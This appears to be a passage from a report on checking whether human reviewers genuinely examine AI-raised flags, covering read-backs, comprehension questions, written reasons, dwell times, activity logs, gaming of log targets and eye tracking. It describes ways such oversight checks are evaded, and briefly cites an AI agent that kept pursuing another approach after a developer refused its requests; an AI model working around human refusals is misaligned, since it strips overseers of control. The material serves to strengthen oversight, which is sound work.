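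Ordinary software should do as much of the checking as possible, because it can compare two amounts reliably. A language model is useful for the parts that officials could phrase in many ways. Given what Chang and colleagues found, the model should receive a list of the conditions in the flag and check the official's restatement for each one, rather than judge whether the two texts are broadly similar.

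The obvious way to defeat this method is to copy the flag. If the flag stays on the screen, the official can paste its wording into the box or retype it without paying attention. A checker that measures similarity would give the copy a perfect score and might reject an honest paraphrase. An official could also ask an AI assistant to reword the flag, which would get past a simple test for copied text.

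Pilots have no text to copy when they repeat a controller's spoken instruction, although some write it down. The office can imitate this by hiding the flag before the official starts typing. That prevents straightforward copying, but people can remember a short sentence for a few seconds without thinking about it. A stronger version leaves the amounts out of the flag, so the official learns only that the payslip and the form disagree and has to open both documents to report the figures. Even then, the official has to restate only what the flag alleges and the facts behind it. Testing the official's judgement is left to quizzes and written justifications.

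Having the official take the figures from the file also guards against the AI's mistakes. If the AI misread the payslip as €1,800 and flagged that number, an official who repeated it would pass, just as a pilot can correctly repeat a controller's wrong heading. If the official instead read €1,500 from the payslip, the figures would not match. A mismatch could mean that either the official or the AI is wrong, so the software should check the original record, not just tell the official to try again.

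The office should ask for restatements only on the 10 irreversible flags, not on all 200. Suppose it also asked for them on the 50 reversible flags in the earlier example, and the official got two of the 60 wrong. A checker with MITRE's error rates would probably catch both but would also reject about five good restatements. The official would soon learn to change the wording until the checker accepted it. With only the 10 irreversible flags, the checker would wrongly reject about one restatement a day, and the official would have time to write properly. Each flag should also raise only one problem where possible, since pilots' errors rose steeply when a message covered four topics.

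If a colleague compares the restatement with the original message, that colleague should not be the second official who gives a separate opinion on an irreversible case, because the restatement would reveal how the first official sees the claim.

When a restatement fails, the software can reopen the flag and point to the part that doesn't match, but it should not supply a corrected sentence for the official to approve, because that would turn the read-back into another button press. The log should keep both the first attempt and the accepted one. An official who guesses, then makes corrections when the software reopens the flag, will end each case with a correct restatement, and only the first attempts will show the guessing.

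## Asking questions and requiring written reasons

A restatement is free text, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. A question with a known answer is easier to mark. A right answer is stronger evidence that the overseer read the flag when people who haven't read it would rarely get the question right.

### What one right answer is worth

Suppose the welfare official reads 60% of flags and answers a four-option question about each one. After reading a flag, the official answers correctly 95% of the time. Otherwise the official guesses and is right 25% of the time. Out of 100 flags, this gives:

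| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag read | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Flag not read | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Of the 67 right answers, 57 are about flags the official read. One right answer therefore raises the probability that the official read that flag from 60% to about 85%, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 9%. A second right answer about the same flag would raise it to about 96%, as long as someone who guesses one answer correctly is no more likely to guess the other correctly.

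The office can also use the official's score to estimate the share of flags read. A score of 67% is 42 points above guessing, and an official who read every flag would score 70 points above it, so this official read about 42/70, or 60%, of the flags. Asking about 20 random flags a day, rather than every flag, gives 100 answers a week, enough to estimate the share to within about 13 percentage points.

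All of this depends on the 25%. If non-readers can do better than that, a right answer is worth less.

| Question | Non-readers who get it right | Probability that the flag was read, after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type the amount on the payslip | 2% | 99% |
| Four equally plausible options | 25% | 85% |
| Four options, two of them obviously wrong | 50% | 74% |
| "Is this claim harmless?" | 98% | 59% |

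The last question is useless, because the answer is "yes" for 196 of the 200 flags.

### Making a question hard to guess and hard to look up

Suppose a flag says that a claimant's April payslip shows more than the form. The office could ask which of these facts, if true, would explain the conflict:

- The employer paid a one-off bonus in April.
- The claimant took unpaid leave in April.
- The claimant had a second job that ended before the claim began.
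- A relative lent the claimant money and paid it into their bank account.

An official who understood the flag will choose the bonus. Unpaid leave would lower the payslip amount, the second job would explain an employer missing from the form, and the loan would explain a bank deposit with no payslip. Each option is the right answer for some other flag in the queue, so someone who hasn't read this flag can't rule any of them out as implausible. Searching the flag for "bonus" or "loan" won't help either, because neither word appears in it.

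The official could still guess well if most flags were of the same kind. If 60% of the questions were about flags caused by a high payslip, someone who always chose the bonus would be right 60% of the time, and a right answer would raise the probability that the official had read the flag only to about 70%. The office should choose the flags it asks about so that each option is right equally often. It can check its questions by giving them to colleagues who haven't seen the flags. If the colleagues score well above 25%, the questions need rewriting.

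An official who sees the question before reading the flag can look for the answer and ignore everything else, so a question meant to measure ordinary reading should appear after the decision, with the flag hidden. Asking after the decision is too late to prevent a mistake, so for an irreversible decision the office should ask before it takes effect, even though the official will then read with the question in mind.

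As with restatements, the correct answer should come from the original records, not from the AI's summary.

### Warnings that make people handle the important words

A method that takes less effort is to make the reviewer do something with the key detail, such as type it. Computer security researchers have tested this on pop-up warnings. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked people to dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly. Its status field counted how many they had dismissed. After two and a half minutes, the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The researchers recorded how many people did so the first time the instruction appeared.

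| Design of the pop-up | Noticed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Status field in yellow on black | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then a forced delay | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the status field before pressing "Yes" | 58% |
| Retype the status field before pressing "Yes" | 73% |

Colour alone made almost no difference. The benefit of the other designs may be somewhat exaggerated, because people annoyed by the extra work had more reason to try the "No" button as soon as it became available.

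A different experiment in the same study shows that retyping a name can make people notice it without making them draw the right conclusion from it. People reviewing online games reached a site, secretly run by the researchers, that asked to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". In one version of the request, they had to retype the publisher's name before installing, and pasting was disabled. Of the 96 people who saw this version, 31 installed the software. Eight of the 31 could not pick the name out of a list shortly afterwards. The other 23 could, but had installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

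### Whether the effect survives repetition

Everyone in the pop-up experiment had seen many repetitions before the test, so it couldn't show whether the designs became less effective with repetition. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of repetitions. As repetition increased, the share of people who noticed the change in an ordinary pop-up fell to about a third. The share did not fall for swiping or retyping, the two designs that forced people to interact with the field.

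In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the ordinary and swipe designs and got a less encouraging result. The table shows the share of people who noticed the change.

| | After 1 pop-up | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Ordinary, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

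Swiping still beat the ordinary pop-up in 2019, but its effect now weakened with repetition. The drop from 55% to 37% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 32 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Busse and colleagues did not retest retyping. In the 2014 experiment, people found retyping annoying and did not get faster at it with practice. That may be part of why it kept working, since a swipe can become a reflex, as cancelling a train's warning horn can.

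In a second experiment with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues gave some participants a small bonus that they would lose by accepting a message from an unknown sender. The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower among people with a bonus at stake. Swiping did remain effective in this experiment. After 20 pop-ups, the share of wrong choices had risen by about 16 points without swiping and by almost nothing with it. The number of messages that people should have refused also varied with the number of repetitions, so this comparison isolates the effect of repetition less well than the rerun does.

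A hospital trial comes closer to the work of reviewing 200 flags a day for a year than a test with twenty pop-ups in a few minutes does. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested ways to stop doctors and other staff from ordering a drug or test for the wrong patient. The trial covered 4,028 staff and 901,776 ordering sessions over about six months. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group had to click once to confirm the patient's identity, and another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

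The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing by 40%. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) later found a 35% drop over eight weeks in one emergency department with a similar typing requirement. Both studies counted orders that someone cancelled and quickly re-entered for another patient, so they missed errors that nobody noticed at the time.

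Typing therefore reduced errors in real work, and did so more than clicking, but well over half of the errors still happened. The case also favoured typing, because people had to type the very details they were getting wrong. Requiring the welfare official to type the claimant's name may prevent mix-ups between claimants, but it is no evidence that the official looked at the income figures.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

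Another approach is to make the reviewer commit to a judgement before the AI gives its own. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual decisions and pushes people to think. Doctors used cognitive forcing before AI, for example by pausing to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of forcing designs with AI advice. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of them. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

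| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much better on these items without the AI. Across all the items, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forcing reduced overreliance more for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is best.

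Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

### Doctors who listened and still gave way

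The trial most relevant to oversight is reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

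Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

The doctors' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, doctors who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 doctors in each group, this doesn't establish that judging first is harmful. A rough 95% confidence interval for its effect in the last block runs from 2 points better to 27 points worse. But a benefit as large as advocates of cognitive forcing had hoped for is unlikely.

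The accuracy of the doctors' first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than the accuracy of their final answers. So these doctors had listened to the recordings and could often classify them correctly, but gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer was from right to wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors, who were neither inattentive nor incompetent in the ordinary sense, doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though their accuracy did not fall. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

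Experience doesn't reliably prevent people from deferring to an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

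The heart-sound trial has limits. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is harder to say what caused the result. The doctors had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Even so, a recorded first judgement should no longer count as a safeguard on its own. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors to make an "independent first-pass assessment". Advice like this needs a further step for cases where the doctor and the AI disagree.

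A first judgement is still valuable as evidence, because it lets an auditor distinguish failures that look identical in an ordinary log.

| First judgement | Final decision | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The reviewer deferred to the AI |
| Wrong | Right | The AI's view helped |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer did not examine the case, lacked the skill or lacked information |

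First judgements can also reveal a failing AI that no individual reviewer has noticed. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the AI is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 74% of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, agreement also drops to 50%. Software can detect this drop while individual reviewers still suspect that the disagreements are their own mistakes.

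In the welfare office, the official could read the claim file without the AI's recommendation, record whether to pay, stop or investigate, and only then see what the AI recommended. If the two answers differ, the official might wrongly switch to the AI's. Irreversible flags already require a second opinion, which can catch this mistake if the second official has seen neither answer. The first official would still know that the system had flagged the claim, so the first judgement wouldn't be fully independent. The procedure would also take time, so the office should use it only for the 10 irreversible flags a day.

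### Reasons, stock phrases and AI-written text

A written reason can show which facts the official relied on and how they interpreted them, which a multiple-choice answer can't. But there is little evidence that asking for reasons improves decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice among the techniques that have reduced overreliance. However, Buçinca and colleagues, whose work it draws on heavily, tested delaying the AI's advice, showing it only on request, and having people decide first. They did not ask people to write reasons. The recommendations below therefore rest mostly on argument.

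Stock phrases are the most familiar problem. An official who has to give a reason 200 times a day will soon settle on a few that the software accepts, such as "explained by holiday pay". Repetition alone doesn't prove carelessness, because many flags have the same explanation. Each reason should therefore name a checkable fact, such as €300 of holiday pay in April.

A colleague can test a sample of reasons by trying to match each one to the right claim out of four similar ones. Stock phrases would not help, so the colleague would be right about 25% of the time. If the colleague does much better, the reasons contain something specific to the case. A drop-down menu would be quicker for the official but would fail this test, because its options are all stock phrases.

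AI-written reasons are a harder problem because they are usually specific. If an official asks an AI assistant to explain why a claim is fine, the explanation may cite the right payslip, month and amount. It would pass the matching test even if the official had read nothing. If the system that raised the flag also drafts the reason, the file will contain only the AI's view.

Blocking paste, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did, removes the easiest way to copy a reason, but people can retype one from another screen. Software that tries to detect AI writing would have very little text to work with in a one-sentence reason, and a false accusation could do serious harm. Asking for a few rough words before any AI text appears is more promising, provided the log keeps those words even if the official later uses an assistant to tidy them. A colleague can also pick a few cases each week and ask the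 official in person, on the same day, what would have changed their mind. Someone who wrote the reason themselves should be able to answer.

It also helps if officials know that someone will read what they write. Busse and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study of "audited" warnings, which told users that others could read their answers. The warnings, which also varied with context, resisted habituation, but the auditing took a lot of extra work.

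### Whether agreeing should need a reason too

Many review systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. This makes agreement the easier choice, and it leaves no written evidence about the decisions most likely to have been approved without real review. The practice seems efficient because disagreements are rarer and someone may want to learn from them.

The pop-up research shows that making one option more work can push people strongly towards another. In one experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to let a game store a harmless website cookie. With an ordinary request, 47 of 82 agreed. When people had to retype the permission before agreeing, but could still refuse with one click, only 7 of 30 agreed. A tired official who can agree with the AI in one click, but has to write a paragraph to disagree, faces the same kind of pressure to agree.

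The welfare office should therefore ask for the same kind of reason whichever way the official decides. If it asks only on the 50 reversible and 10 irreversible flags, and each reason takes 30 seconds to write, the official will spend half an hour a day on them. The office should not ask for reasons on the 140 trivial flags.

The office may sometimes want to make one choice harder, for example because wrongly stopping a rent payment is worse than paying for another week. Requiring more work before an official can stop a payment will probably reduce wrongful stops, but it may also reduce justified ones, because it doesn't help the official tell the two apart.

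## Reading review times and activity logs

Answering questions and writing reasons takes up the official's time, but review software usually keeps logs without any extra work from the official. These logs typically show when a flag appeared, which documents the official opened, and what the official decided and when. An auditor can use them to calculate the dwell time, which is the time between a flag appearing on the screen and the official closing or answering it.

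Review times and activity logs can rule out a careful review much more reliably than they can confirm one. An official who closes a long flag after four seconds can't have read it all, just as Cigna's doctors can't have read patients' files in 1.2 seconds. But a review time of four minutes doesn't show that the official read the flag, because they may have been on the phone.

### How long a flag takes to read

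Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 250-word flag takes 63 seconds to read.

| Speed | Words a minute | Time for 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the range for most adults | 175 | 86 seconds |
| Average | 238 | 63 seconds |
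| Fast end of the range for most adults | 300 | 50 seconds |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 33 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 23 seconds |
| Understanding suffers severely above this speed | 1,000 | 15 seconds |

An average reader gets through about 16 words in four seconds. Reading all 250 in that time would take a speed of 3,750 words a minute, so a four-second decision cannot rest on a full reading. The skimming and scanning speeds are rougher estimates than the others. They come from Carver, an earlier researcher who thought that people switch between five distinct reading speeds, but Brysbaert found evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

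The welfare office should not make 63 seconds the minimum review time. Most participants in these studies were university students. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower, and some careful readers are faster. A 15-second cut-off would miss many officials who only skimmed, but it would rarely lead to an unfair accusation.

Even a 15-second minimum can be too strict if the flags follow a template. An official who has seen the same standard wording hundreds of times needs to read only what changes. If 30 of the 250 words are new, they take about 8 seconds to read, so four seconds is still too short, but it is enough if only the claimant's name and two amounts are new. The office should therefore calculate the minimum from the words that differ from the template. It should also add up the time the official had the flag open across all visits, because someone may read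 a flag, leave to check something, and return only to record the decision.

A short dwell time also doesn't prove the decision was careless. If the official reads in the first line that two records spell an employer's name differently, they may reasonably stop reading.

### Dwell times in hospitals

Hospitals have the most data on dwell time, because their software interrupts doctors with pop-up alerts and logs when they close them. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) reports a median of 8 seconds for 25,965 alerts about possible drug interactions, recorded over three years. Doctors closed the ten most frequent alerts faster than alerts that occurred only once, and doctors in training took longer than other prescribers. The longest dwell time was 82 minutes, and it is unlikely that anybody spent that long reading. A few such cases can badly distort the mean, so the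 median is a better summary.

Times were shorter still at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, studied the 75 most common alerts there, which appeared 1.2 million times in 17 months. They left out drug-interaction alerts, which they could not time accurately, and any alert open for more than ten minutes. Staff closed 67% of alerts about inpatients and 39% of those about outpatients in under three seconds.

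Whether three seconds is too short depends on the alert. One common alert at Duke read, "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." That takes less than two seconds to read. Another, which used 36 words to say that nobody had entered the patient's weight for calculating doses, would take about nine seconds. The median response time for inpatient alerts of that kind, which asked for missing information, was 2.1 seconds. Most doctors can't have been reading such alerts in full, but they may have recognised the message. Elias and colleagues say they can't rule this out, though they suspect many of the fastest responses were habit.

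Duke's doctors spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety, compared with 2.6 on other kinds. This could reflect greater care, but safety alerts were also rarer, perhaps harder to interpret, and more often took extra work to close. Inpatient alerts that staff could accept with one click had a median of 2.2 seconds, while those that required typing or choosing from a menu had a median of 7.1. Some of the extra time certainly went into typing, though some may have gone into thinking. An office that wants to distinguish the two should log when the official starts to answer as well as when they finish.

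More time does not reliably lead to better decisions either. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had 127 students prescribe drugs for fictional patients. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the first 60 orders, depending on the group. Everyone then received the same ten alerts.

| Alerts in the first part | Median dwell time on the same ten alerts | Correct responses |
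|---|---|---|
| On 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 87% |
| On 50% of orders | 10.8 seconds | 91% |
| On 80% of orders | 10.2 seconds | 86% |

Students who had seen many alerts spent about a third less time on each, but answered just as accurately. Baysari and colleagues suggest these students had learned that reading the alerts was unnecessary. Or the students may just have learned where on the alert to look. They had little medical knowledge and had been told to work fast, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

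Screen design also affects review times. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Median decision time | Forbidden actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16 seconds | 55% |
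| The action's exact details | 23 seconds | 43% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps in time order | 39 seconds | 33% |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 33 seconds | 24% |

People given more information took longer and made fewer bad approvals. But people who saw the slowest screen's facts in a better order were about five seconds faster and approved fewer forbidden actions, though the difference in approvals could be due to chance. An auditor who ranked the screens by time spent would have wrongly picked the slowest one. Review times are comparable only between reviewers who use the same screen for the same kind of flag.

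### Whether the reviewer opened the evidence

An unopened document can be stronger evidence of inattention than a short dwell time. If the AI flags a mismatch between the payslip and the form without giving the figures, an official who never opened the payslip can't have compared them, however long the flag stayed on the screen. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends measuring whether people who look things up with a chatbot click on its sources. Someone who relies heavily on the answers and rarely checks them may be relying on them too much, even if the usual measures show no problem.

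Opening a document doesn't show that the official read it, so it also matters when they opened it and for how long. A payslip the official opened after deciding can't have influenced the decision. One they opened for only a second probably didn't influence it either, unless they already knew where to find the amount.

More detailed logs can help, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people doing three tasks, such as planning a trip, with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers.

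Some participants who accepted false information had first hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions. Their logs would show a lot of time and activity, which an auditor could easily mistake for careful checking. The patterns are also correlations from one group recruited at two universities. An office could use them to choose cases to review more closely, but not to decide that a particular official was careless.

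### Why correction rates mislead

Regulators such as the ICO suggest tracking how often reviewers reject an AI's outputs. Rejecting a request for approval means refusing it, and rejecting a warning means dismissing it. Either a high or a low rejection rate can be right.

At one large teaching hospital, prescribers dismissed 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, but pharmacists who reviewed some of the dismissals recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Many of the alerts were false alarms, partly because the software didn't use facts about the individual patient. We therefore can't tell from the dismissal rate whether prescribers read the alerts carefully or dismissed them by reflex.

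The click can also be a poor record of what the reviewer eventually did. In a study described in HealthExec's *High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, hospital staff initially dismissed 82% of 487 medication alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned within 24 hours. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the alerts, but an auditor who counted only clicks would have missed the ones that the alerts prompted.

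Software can check for such changes automatically. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* describes a method that checks whether an alert is still present later in a patient's stay, instead of what the doctor clicked. Of 11,428 alerts, 56% went away, including 81% of those for drug interactions and 48% of those for duplicate prescriptions. An alert may also go away because the treatment is finished, so this method can overstate the effect of alerts, while click data can understate it.

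Counting corrections can mislead in a different way with AI agents. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent carried on with another approach. A log would show several corrections, although the developer may not have prevented anything.

Comparing reviewers is even harder, because they may not get the same cases. Suppose the AI asks three officials to approve payments. Ana handles simple claims, 1% of which should be refused, while Ben and Carla handle complicated ones, 10% of which should be refused.

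| Official | Bad payments refused | Good payments wrongly refused | Overall correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Ben | 75% | 5% | 12% |
| Carla | 20% | 4% | 5.6% |

Ben and Ana are equally good at the job, but Ben looks twice as strict. Carla approves four out of five bad payments, yet her rate is almost the same as Ana's. The office can avoid this problem by randomly assigning claims of each type to the officials. Even then, if two equally careful officials each review 1,000 claims with a true correction rate of 5.7%, their rates could easily differ by up to 2 percentage points through luck.

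Rejection rates also depend on the form of the request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. An official who reviews whole claims should therefore have a different benchmark from one who approves single payments.

### Changes over a shift and over months

A reviewer's own earlier records are often a better comparison than a colleague's. If a reviewer spends 60 seconds on a typical flag at nine in the morning and 15 seconds on a similar one at four in the afternoon, tiredness and practice are both plausible causes. If the reviewer is back to about 60 seconds the next morning, tiredness is more likely, because the effect of practice would have lasted overnight. The office needs to mix easy and hard flags evenly through the day, because a pile of urgent cases at nine would produce the same pattern.

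Duke's hospital introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that doctors could close only after giving a reason or a plan. The median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 in the third and stayed there. Practice may explain some of the drop, since doctors may have learned the menu, but they may also have stopped thinking about the answer, and the times alone fit both explanations.

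Several measures together give a better picture than one alone. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed, over seven months, 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 28% to 42%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%.

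The median time to complete a review, however, rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The clock started when the agent submitted the code, so the figure includes the hours the code spent waiting for someone to look at it. An auditor who mistook this for reading time would conclude that the reviewers had become more than three times as thorough. A dwell time should start when the reviewer opens the item.

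Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the AI agents received updates during those months, and better code would also lead to more approvals, fewer requests for changes and fewer comments. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, it is unclear which explanation is right.

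Research on hospital alerts has the same gap. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of the subject. Ten reported how often staff overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and two reported response times. Only one review defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy.

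Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it rightly focuses on the quality of responses, because a reviewer who becomes faster and stays accurate is not a problem. Logs alone aren't enough to calculate it, since someone has to judge which responses were appropriate.

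### When a log measure becomes a target

These measures work best when nobody is trying to score well on them. If the welfare office announces that every flag must stay open for 30 seconds, or that good officials correct 5% of the AI's outputs, officials under pressure can meet the target without examining anything more closely.

| Target | Easy way to meet it | What would show up in the data |
|---|---|---|
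| A minimum time per flag | Wait until the button works, then click | Times bunch just above the minimum, whatever the length of the flag |
| A high average time | Leave flags open while doing something else | Long times with another window in front; totals that exceed the working day |
| Opening every document | Open and close each one at once | Documents open for a second or less, always in the same order |
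| A minimum correction rate | Make small or arbitrary changes | Corrections that cluster before a deadline, rarely affect the payment or do not survive a second look |

A forced delay may be useful, since a 30-second wait was one of the three designs that together reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. But once the software imposes a wait, a dwell time of 31 seconds is no longer evidence that anyone chose to spend it reading. The office can still check whether review times vary with the length of the flag. Someone who takes 63 seconds over 250 new words should take about 25 seconds over 100 and about two minutes over 500. An official could imitate this pattern by waiting longer on longer flags, but that would take almost as much work as reading them.

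Idle windows are easy to spot in the total review time. If the official's 200 flags average three minutes each, the total is ten hours, which is too long for a normal working day unless several flags were open at once. For a single flag, the software can record whether its window was in front and whether the official scrolled or clicked. Stillness alone is weak evidence of inattention, because people often keep still while they read. Liu and colleagues counted three seconds without activity as idle, but an average reader can read 12 words in that time.

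Token corrections are the most harmful of these tricks, because they can stop a payment to someone who is entitled to it. An official who is two corrections short on a Friday might refuse two doubtful-looking claims or change the spelling of two employers' names. The office can look for a rise in corrections near the end of each counting period and have a colleague re-examine a sample of claims without knowing what the official decided. If the colleague would have refused the "corrected" claims no more often than the rest, the corrections were probably arbitrary.

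## Using eye tracking and attention-aware displays

An activity log can show that a flag was open in the front window even if the official was looking at a phone. An eye tracker can provide some of the missing evidence. It consists of a camera, usually under the screen or in a pair of glasses, and software that estimates many times a second where the person is looking.

### From a picture of the eye to a log entry

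Most eye trackers shine infrared light, which people can't see, at the eye. According to *RELAY*, a study that tested one tracker with an artificial eye, the camera usually picks up the pupil and a bright spot where the light reflects off the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The pupil typically looks like a dark disc because little of the light comes back out of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the spot, and the software uses the gap between them to calculate the direction of gaze. Eyes differ in shape and size, so each person first has to calibrate the tracker by looking at dots in known positions on the screen.

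The software then turns the estimates into a log entry in four steps:

1. The tracker estimates where the official is looking, for example 60 times a second.
2. The software separates fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, from the rapid jumps between them. A common rule counts any movement slower than 30 degrees a second as part of a fixation.
3. It checks whether each fixation falls inside a region drawn around the flag.
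4. It records the flag as "looked at" if the fixations in that region last long enough and start before a time limit.

Whoever sets up the system has to choose the region, the minimum duration and the time limit.

The region can't be too small, because most trackers of this kind are accurate to half a degree at best, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*. *Eye tracker calibration* compares manufacturers' figures for 15 models, which range from 0.3 to 0.75 degrees, and warns that laboratories may not achieve them. For someone sitting 65 cm from the screen, half a degree is about 6 mm, or roughly one line of text. The tracker can show whether the official looked at the flag or at a payslip beside it, but it can't reliably show whether they looked at the line with the €1,500 or the one above. The office can reduce this problem by leaving plenty of space around the important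 figures.

A minimum duration that works for an icon is far too short for text. Researchers sometimes count 200 milliseconds as a look, which is long enough to read about one word. For a 250-word flag about a payslip, the office might require a fixation on each of the two amounts and the same 15-second minimum it uses for dwell time.

The time limit depends on the work. In a control room it may be a few seconds, while the welfare official can look at any time before deciding.

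Even with sensible settings, the log will sometimes be wrong.

| What happens | Log entry | What the official knows |
|---|---|---|
| The official changes posture, and every estimate shifts by 2 cm | Not looked at | What the flag says |
| The official reads a printed copy | Not looked at | What the flag says |
| The official's eyes rest briefly on the flag on the way to the "dismiss" button | Looked at, if the minimum is too short | Almost nothing |
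| The official stares at the flag while thinking about something else | Looked at | Perhaps nothing |

Trackers also lose data, for instance when glasses or eyelids hide the pupil. This happens even with researchers on hand to help. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) discarded part of the results for two of 25 people because the tracker would not calibrate properly. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) excluded 6 of 36 people after failures in the tracking or the display. A log should have a separate entry for "no data" so nobody mistakes a lost signal for an official who looked away.

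### Displays that direct attention

Most of the research uses gaze to help people rather than to check on them. An attention-aware interface detects what the user is paying attention to and changes what it shows, for example by highlighting a warning the user seems to have missed.

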